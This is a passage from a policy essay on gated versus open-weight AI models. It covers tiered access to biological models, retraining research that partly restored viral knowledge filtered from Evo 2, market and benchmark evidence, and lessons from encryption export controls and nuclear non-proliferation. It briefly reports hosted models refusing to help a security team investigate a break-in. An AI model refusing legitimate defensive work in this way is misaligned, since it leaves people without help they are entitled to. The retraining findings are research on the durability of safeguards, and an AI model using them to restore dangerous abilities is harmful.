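The last column shows the biggest disagreement. IAPS and the framework see much less reason to restrict a capability that a free model already has. This prevents pointless restrictions, but it also lets the least careful developer set the standard for all the others. To address this, the framework recommends that developers regularly check whether many small increases in risk have added up to a large one. Toh and Jain's tiers avoid this problem, but they could lead an American company to check customers' passports before providing a capability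 those customers can download from a Chinese website.

Under the framework, if a model turns out to be red after publication, the developer can't recall it, and responsibility passes to the websites that distribute it and the companies that host it.

### Biological models

A biological AI model learns from DNA, proteins or laboratory measurements instead of ordinary text. Scientists use such models to design medicines and vaccines. Only a few of the models could also help somebody make a pathogen more dangerous, so the field is well suited to leaving nearly everything open and restricting a small part.

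The restriction can begin with the data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a call to prevent misuse of increasingly capable biological AI. They would govern certain data as strictly as sensitive health records and leave most biological data open, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sorts pathogen data into five levels by how much each kind would add to a model's dangerous abilities, and matches technical restrictions to each level. Its governance plan covers newly created data, which is realistic because nobody can recall data already on the internet.

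In a framework written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter and Butchello give each finished model a risk level from 1 to 4. At most levels, people who only use the model on somebody else's server face lighter checks than people who download a copy.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it on a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
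| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns one virus used in gene therapy, and probably wouldn't work for others | Identified users with a reason to need it | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
| 4, high | Learned from dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory results to confirm its predictions | Identified users with a specific project | Identified users with a reason to need it |

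The host's lightest check is to confirm an email address and an affiliation. To establish a reason for access, it might also hold a video call or inspect a passport, and look for publications or a relevant employer. To verify a specific project, it would read the grant documents or call a colleague. Companies that sell synthetic DNA already make similar checks, and often go further for risky orders.

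Hosting can also widen access. A biologist who can't program, or has no large computer, gets more from a model on a web page than from downloaded weights. So hosting is one of the few restrictions that could leave many legitimate users better off than open release would.

The column for full models is the weaker part of the plan. At levels 3 and 4, it relies on a licence that forbids users from sharing their copy, and Meta's LLaMA leaked within a week under a similar arrangement. Carter and Butchello suggest letting approved researchers work with the weights on a protected server that blocks downloads, which seems much safer.

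### What exists so far

Several organisations already run or plan such schemes. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) set up tiered access to the data and tools from a study of how well DNA companies screen their orders. This allowed the findings to appear in *Science* without giving everyone the material behind them.

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a restricted model for the life sciences, in April 2026. In May it began paying for selected outside developers to use the model in pandemic preparedness, and offered federal agencies early access (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). The developers can build warning systems, diagnostic tests and vaccine tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. CEPI, the international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, plans to offer tiered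 access to its own data and models, based on how easily people could misuse each item.

General arrangements are less advanced. In February, Jaime Yassif of NTI wrote that the organisation still had to define its risk tiers clearly and build a platform to demonstrate them. Without a shared platform, each laboratory has to check its own users. One small organisation told Carter and Butchello that staff time and legal fees were a key obstacle. A university group whose staff change every few years may not keep the checks going. Many journals also require authors to publish their data and tools, so a scientist who wants to restrict access to them may have to negotiate with the editor.

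Some obstacles are about trust. Foreign researchers may not want to depend on a platform run by the US government. One person Carter and Butchello interviewed said that some scientists might hesitate to identify themselves, for fear of losing funding over their research interests. Checks on affiliation also favour famous institutions over new ones, particularly those in poorer countries. Human reviewers who can accept an unusual explanation can help reduce this bias, but they cost more than automatic checks.

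### Do the exclusions hold?

Evo 2 is an open-weight model of DNA. Its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, and reported that the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect such viruses. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether someone with the weights could undo this protection.

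It didn't hold reliably. After further training, the model recovered some of the missing knowledge, in some cases quickly, and what it learned about some viruses carried over to their close relatives but much less to more distant groups. Wei and colleagues also found that some relevant information was already inside the model before retraining, though it didn't appear in the model's ordinary answers. These results are computer predictions, and nobody made anything with them. The retrained model's predictions of the effects of mutations still agreed only weakly with laboratory measurements.

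A year later, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) described a more controlled experiment. The researchers trained protein models of many sizes from scratch. For some models, they left all viral proteins and their relatives out of the training data, and for others they left out only proteins from viruses that infect humans. They then measured how much it cost to restore the lost ability. Cost is the right measure because the effect of filtering an open-weight model's data can always be undone, and a developer can only hope to make this too expensive for most people. The researchers still call the protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem.

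These tests strengthen the case for controlling data as well as models. Wei and colleagues retrained Evo 2 on material that anyone could obtain. If the most sensitive new laboratory results stay behind managed access, an attacker who downloads the model won't have the data to fill the gaps in its training. Attackers can still get data that is already public, so filtering it out of training is a poor reason to publish a model that would otherwise sit at level 4.

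### Inside a bank, a university and a defence ministry

Institutions have to divide their own tasks in the same way. In 2023 OCBC, a bank in Singapore, gave its 30,000 staff a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's cloud. By 2025 it also had about 30 internal tools built on open-weight models, the Wall Street Journal reported. The bank used Google's Gemma to summarise documents, Alibaba's Qwen to help programmers and DeepSeek to analyse market trends. A bank with several interchangeable models can use a cheap one for simple jobs and replace any model whose supplier changes its terms.

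The computing centre shared by the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society offers researchers a service called Chat AI. It runs open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen on the centre's own chips, and has also offered OpenAI's models through Microsoft on the same page. Privacy was a main reason for building it. When a researcher uses a local model, the conversation is stored only in her browser. To use one of OpenAI's models, she has to send her text to an outside company. She chooses between them, knowing how sensitive her text is.

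The US Department of War has bought hosted models for its staff since December 2025 through a site called GenAI.mil, which began with Google's Gemini. Some military work can't go to an outside server. Wired reported in November 2025 that Lilt, a translation company that helps the military analyse foreign intelligence, has to install its software on government machines with no internet connection. Lilt had used its own models or open-weight ones, and could consider OpenAI's only after OpenAI published gpt-oss. The department's later quarrel with Anthropic illustrates the argument about continuity, since a customer that falls out with a hosted supplier has to find a replacement, while weights on its own machines keep working.

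All three institutions could afford staff to run their own models. For a small clinic, a hosted service with a good privacy contract may be safer than a local model that nobody updates.

### When the division lasts

Restricting a model makes sense only while it can do something that open models can't. That was still the case for hacking in July 2026, when the strongest closed models could fully exploit browser flaws that the open model Kimi K3 could not. If open models had done equally well, Anthropic's checks would mainly have inconvenienced honest customers.

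Someone also has to be able to tell the tiers apart by testing, and Evo 2 shows how this can go wrong. Its developers tested the model as released and saw little knowledge of the excluded viruses, but Wei and colleagues found more by looking inside the model and retraining it. An official who relied on the first test would have put the model in too low a tier. For open weights, testing has to include what a skilled person could do to the model after its release.

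Approval has to be quick in an emergency. In July, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's response team investigate a break-in. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a website about defence, proposes emergency access for qualified defenders during a major incident, with a record of everything they do. Biology has the same problem. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a researcher at the University of Virginia, suggests that the five-level scheme might have restricted much of the early research on the virus when scientists everywhere needed it. A scheme for pathogen data therefore needs a way to lower the level within hours during an outbreak.

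People who are refused access also need a way to challenge the decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which helps if they left out a document but doesn't correct a bad judgement, since the same company decides both times. Glasswing's foreign members couldn't even reapply when they lost access to Mythos 5 in June. An independent reviewer would slow some decisions, so it would be best to give a fast first answer and let people appeal to the reviewer afterwards.

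Finally, restrictions should end when good substitutes appear. OpenAI lifted its restriction on GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the full model after others had shown that they could reproduce it. A gatekeeper that earns money or influence from a restriction has less reason to lift it promptly, so it would help if restrictions expired unless somebody renewed them.

Letting a restriction expire because a substitute exists is harder to justify in biology, where only a few well-equipped laboratories may be able to use the substitute. That is a poor reason to give everyone the same ability. Before lifting a restriction, the reviewer should check whether the people it was meant to stop already have the substitute.

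## What does the evidence say about which regime is gaining ground?

A reviewer deciding whether to lift a restriction needs to know how far the alternatives have spread, but the answer depends on the measure. In late November 2026 the best closed model was 18 points ahead of the best open-weight one on a common index, while around the same time four open-weight models handled just over half the traffic on a large routing service. A regime can be dominant in at least five ways: by having the most capable models, being used the most, earning the most money, supplying the models other people build on, or being what the law allows by default.

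### Who has the most capable models?

Closed models are clearly ahead. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra at 57, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, at 46. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships in November. Tom's Hardware then put Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and K3.1 Pro at 47. Fable leads other closed models only at its most expensive setting. One step down, it ties with its closest rivals at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still put the gap between closed and open models at 11 to 12 points, a figure that seems to leave out the November releases.

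It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because the tests keep changing. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported a gap of 6 points in April. The gap was 3 points in late October, then rose to 12 when the company introduced a new version of the index, although neither leading model had changed. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both versions, while K3.1 Pro fell from 55, the score listed in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, to 46.

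Moonshot's own test results, reproduced in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, suggest why. A set of scientific research tasks makes up 15% of the new index, and K3.1 Pro scored 38.1 on it while GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1. That difference alone would put K3.1 Pro 4.5 points behind (0.15 × 30). The index also replaced Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, with a refined set of 1,000. K3.1 Pro was only 2.5 points behind Astra on the full exam but 26.4 behind on the refined set, which has a weight of 10% and so would add another 2.6 points. If Artificial Analysis measured similar scores, these two tests explain about 7 of the 11 points between the models.

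So the old index probably overrated K3.1 Pro by giving science too little weight. The model's fall on the refined exam might also mean that Moonshot had tuned it to the public questions, though the new set may just contain more of the questions it gets wrong. Tests that are private or have held-out answers now make up 60% of the index, which makes such tuning harder.

Raschka avoids the changing tests by using one fixed version of another score, the Progress Index. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 had 368 points and K3.1 Pro had 337, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, the model matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3. These four releases show no clear trend.

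An overall score also doesn't show how quickly a particular restricted ability spreads. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Anthropic was still ahead because it had a stronger model by then, but anyone with enough chips could get almost the same ability, on that test, as the one it had restricted in April.

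### Who serves the most use?

The best public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. It handled 252 trillion tokens in the week of 23 to 29 November, according to etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 alone handled 100 trillion, as many as *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of the service, analysed in total. That model, another from DeepSeek and two from Z.ai, all with public weights, handled about 130 trillion, or 52% of the week's total. A year earlier, OpenRouter handled about 7 trillion tokens a week, and only one of its nine most used models was Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

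Some reports exaggerate this lead. The claim that Chinese models handled 11.9 times as many tokens as American ones is based on only the top nine models. Another 72 trillion tokens went to lower-ranked models, many of them presumably American. The lead is also much smaller when measured in requests instead of tokens. In the week of 5 to 11 October, Chinese models received about 48% of requests, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026).

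OpenRouter also covers only a small part of the market. Yicai Global notes that its figures leave out consumer apps, cloud platforms, developers' own services and models that organisations run on their own machines. They therefore exclude ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, as well as users such as a hospital running K3 on its own servers. China alone now uses more than 500 trillion tokens a day, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). That is about 14 times OpenRouter's daily total for the whole world.

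Surveys of businesses have suggested the opposite. In late 2025 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that open-weight models handled 11% of companies' language-model use, down from 19% a year earlier. But RedMonk cites a report in which Chinese open-weight models' share of business tokens on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in mid-2026. The two figures cover different customers, since companies that want a contract with a single supplier have little reason to use a routing service like OpenRouter. Menlo's figure predates K3 and GLM-5.3, so it is weak evidence about business use now.

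Most of the open-weight use on OpenRouter is hosted too, so the token figures reveal very little about how many people run models themselves.

### Who earns the money?

Spending is much more concentrated than use. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) estimated spending on OpenRouter over four weeks in March and April from each developer's tokens and prices.

| Developer | Share of tokens | Share of estimated spending | Average price per million tokens |
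|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.3% | 46.3% | $7.95 |
| OpenAI | 9.8% | 24.2% | $5.25 |
| Google | 13.3% | 7.0% | $1.12 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 12.7% | 4.6% | $0.77 |
| DeepSeek | 6.3% | 0.9% | $0.30 |

Anthropic and OpenAI together handled 22% of the tokens and received about 70% of the money, while the six Chinese developers that Codesota lists handled 52% of the tokens and received 22% of the money. DeepSeek's traffic has grown a great deal since April, but its prices are so low that even a very large increase brings in little money.

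Revenue understates the value of open-weight models. A bank that runs one on its own machines pays for chips and electricity, so its spending counts as revenue for Nvidia or a power company. Cheap models also save money for customers who never use them if they force other developers to cut prices. In November Anthropic charged $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received for Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The Dong-A Ilbo presents American companies' price cuts as a response to Chinese competition, although cheaper computing could have led to some of them anyway.

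### Whose models do others build on?

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, and people have made more than 200,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen. In March, Alibaba's models had more altered versions than Google's and Meta's combined, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen.

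Chinese state media also report more than 10 billion total downloads of Chinese open models. They gave the same figure in July and November, so it can't show how fast downloads have grown since the summer.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated program may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a hosting company may download it once and serve a million people. These figures also exclude closed models, so they can't show whether open weights are gaining on closed ones. They do show that developers who choose open weights have moved from American models to Chinese ones.

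Companies also build on hosted models. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, has made Claude the default in its main products, according to the investor Tunguz. He also describes the risk that a supplier will withdraw access. On 12 November OpenAI cut off Cursor, which makes a programming tool, after SpaceX bought the company. Cursor lost little because OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic and Anthropic increased its allowance the same day. The loss would have been much greater for a product that depended on a single supplier.

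### What does the law allow by default?

In most countries a developer may publish weights without permission. But the changes in 2026 mostly moved towards requiring it, with the American directive in June, the chip rule in November and China's proposed licences. Chinese policy is mixed. In early November, while the draft controls were still open for comment, the Cyberspace Administration of China helped host a conference whose main theme was open source, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*.

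Written law is also an incomplete measure, because it leaves out informal pressure. No published rule required OpenAI to get the government's approval for GPT-5.6's first customers.

### What developers have chosen

Developers' decisions about what to release may be the best early sign of change, since use and revenue depend on them. Of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking in the summer, 51% were open in some form, but many companies now publish their smaller models and keep the largest ones closed.

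Meta, for example, launched the closed Muse Spark in April and promised to open it later. In August it announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Spark, and said it would release the weights soon. By the time RedMonk wrote about it, Meta had announced a newer version without having published the weights of the first.

Alibaba has moved in a similar direction and offers Qwen4-Max only as a hosted service. Other Chinese developers have continued to publish very large models since the government proposed its export controls on 16 October. Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026) covers iFlytek's release, and Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* covers the two most recent releases.

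| Date in 2026 | Developer and model | Status of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | Public by 27 October |
| 22 October | iFlytek Spark-X2.6, 293 billion parameters | Public |
| 23 October | Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion | Public since 4 November |
| 16 November | Alibaba Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| 3 December | MiniMax M4, 2.74 trillion | Promised |
| 4 December | Alibaba Qwen4-35B-A3B, a small model | Public |

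K3.1 Pro is the most informative case because Moonshot published it within two weeks even though it exceeds the draft's limit of two trillion parameters. M4 also exceeds the limit, so it will be the next test. EconoTimes reports that a document attributed to DeepSeek would sort future models into three release tiers based on how they compare with the best open-weight and frontier models. If the document is genuine, one of the most open developers plans to decide on releases model by model.

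Licences have become stricter as well. According to Tunguz, Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires any host with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. Amazon and Microsoft would therefore need a Chinese company's approval to sell access to it. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary permissive licence.

American support for open weights comes increasingly from Nvidia. In September, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for about $13 billion. In October, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection released models that companies can run on their own servers, and Reflection had more than 40 launch partners, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Tunguz sees these investments as a defence against Nvidia's own cloud customers, because open models stop a few closed developers from controlling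 the market for AI.

The purchase is good for open weights if Nvidia keeps funding the site. It also puts the leading AI chips, a family of open models, the main website for distributing other open models and the founding team of llama.cpp under one company. Nvidia could make some models harder to find or make new software work best on its own chips, though it couldn't recall existing copies.

### Encryption in the 1990s

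The United States has tried before to allow a technology in one form and restrict it in another. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Companies could sell strong products at home, but exported versions usually had keys of only 40 bits, which allow about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student found one such key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The 128-bit keys sold in the United States had about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

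Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle online. The rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first, according to the news site SAN. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a list with far fewer restrictions. An appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Regulators relaxed the rules again before the rehearing, and the case ended without a final appellate decision.

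Bernstein's lawsuit was only part of the reason for the change. Foreign companies sold strong encryption, online shops needed it, and American software makers were losing sales. People also got American programs out of the country, most famously by printing the source code of PGP, an email encryption program, as a book and scanning it abroad.

The weak versions caused trouble long after the rules had ended. Browsers and servers agree on an encryption method when they connect, and many servers still accepted export-grade methods to support old browsers. In 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, in which an attacker between the two sides could ask the server for a 512-bit export-grade key. Faulty browsers would accept the key even though they hadn't requested one, and breaking it took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of websites with trusted certificates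 were vulnerable at first, including many in the United States, even though the weaker encryption had been meant for foreigners.

Hosted AI is less likely to leave this kind of damage behind, because a provider can remove an old version from its own servers. Published weights are more like the export-grade ciphers. Moonshot removed dangerous cyber data before publishing K3.1 Pro, but the model still came within a few points of Mythos 5 on a key benchmark, according to Colville. If the missing data also makes K3.1 Pro worse at noticing flaws in the code it writes, those flaws could end up in other people's software and stay there.

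It is also unclear whether Bernstein's argument would protect someone who publishes weights. According to SAN, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sees no reason to treat weights automatically as speech, unlike research papers and source code that people can read. A company that lost access to Anthropic's models in June sued the government, but the lawsuit concerned the scope of export law and didn't raise this question.

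### Nuclear technology

The division between civilian and military nuclear technology has lasted much better. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today.

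Alliances and the fear of retaliation helped, but the treaty also controls a material that inspectors can find and weigh. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs around 90%. Reaching that level takes a plant with thousands of centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a weapon. Its inspectors seal containers, install cameras and test dust for traces of enriched uranium.

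Even so, civilian nuclear technology brings a country much closer to a bomb. Enriching uranium to 4% takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Retraining an open-weight model is similar, because someone else has already done the most expensive part.

### What AI shares with each

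Model weights resemble encryption software, and chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. The provider of a hosted service can see each use and stop it, an advantage that neither encryption software nor uranium had.

| Feature | Encryption software | Weapons-grade uranium | Weights | Chips | Hosted services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to copy | Yes | No | Yes | No | No, each answer needs computing |
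| Hard to make | No | Yes | Yes, near the frontier | Yes | Yes, near the frontier |
| Inspectors can track it | No | Mostly | No | Large clusters; smuggled chips often escape | Yes, with the provider's help |
| Authorities can withdraw it | No | Sometimes | No | Rarely, after a sale | Yes |

The comparison between chips and uranium has a serious weakness. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes, while the computing power needed for a fixed level of AI ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If uranium worked the same way, a bomb that needs 25 kilograms today would need less than 1 kilogram in three years. A limit on chips can keep countries from getting the newest capabilities, but it becomes less effective over time at keeping them from older ones.

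Uranium inspections also rest on a treaty that nearly every country has signed, whereas no international body inspects data centres. The chip controls are mostly American, and the countries they restrict have a strong incentive to make their own chips.

### Indicators

The evidence doesn't show that either regime is replacing the other. The gated regime leads clearly in capability and revenue, and the owners of large computing clusters are increasing their share. The distributed regime has gained most in developers' everyday use, where a cheap model is often good enough. Some companies that used to publish more freely now keep their flagship models closed or use stricter licences. These changes deserve the most attention because they could reduce the supply of open weights before any law does. The thresholds in the last column are rough judgements about how large a change would matter.

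| Indicator | Latest reading | Direction | What would change the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores on the Artificial Analysis index | 65 closed, 47 open | Gated | A gap under 5 points for six months on mostly private tests |
| Spread of restricted hacking ability | GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview on one test within five months | Distributed | No open-weight model matching Mythos 5 across several tests by June 2027 |
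| OpenRouter traffic | 52% through four open-weight models | Distributed | A share below a third for several months |
| Business surveys | 11% open-weight in late 2025 | Gated, but out of date | A new survey that puts open weights above 25% |
| Spending on OpenRouter | About 70% to Anthropic and OpenAI in April | Gated | A share below half |
| Downloads | 41% for Chinese models over a year | From American to Chinese open weights | Nothing in this figure alone, since it excludes closed models |
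| Largest models | Moonshot published K3.1 Pro; Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed | Mixed | MiniMax keeping M4 closed, or a leading American company publishing its flagship |
| Licences | Extra conditions for large hosts of K3 and GLM-5.3 | Gated | The next flagships from Moonshot and Z.ai under permissive licences |
| Law on publishing weights | Usually allowed; licences proposed in China | Moving towards gated | China dropping the licences, or refusing one that was meant to be automatic |
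| Ownership of AI computing power | 71% with five American companies, up from 63% | Gated | Several years of decline, or large public clusters open to outside developers |
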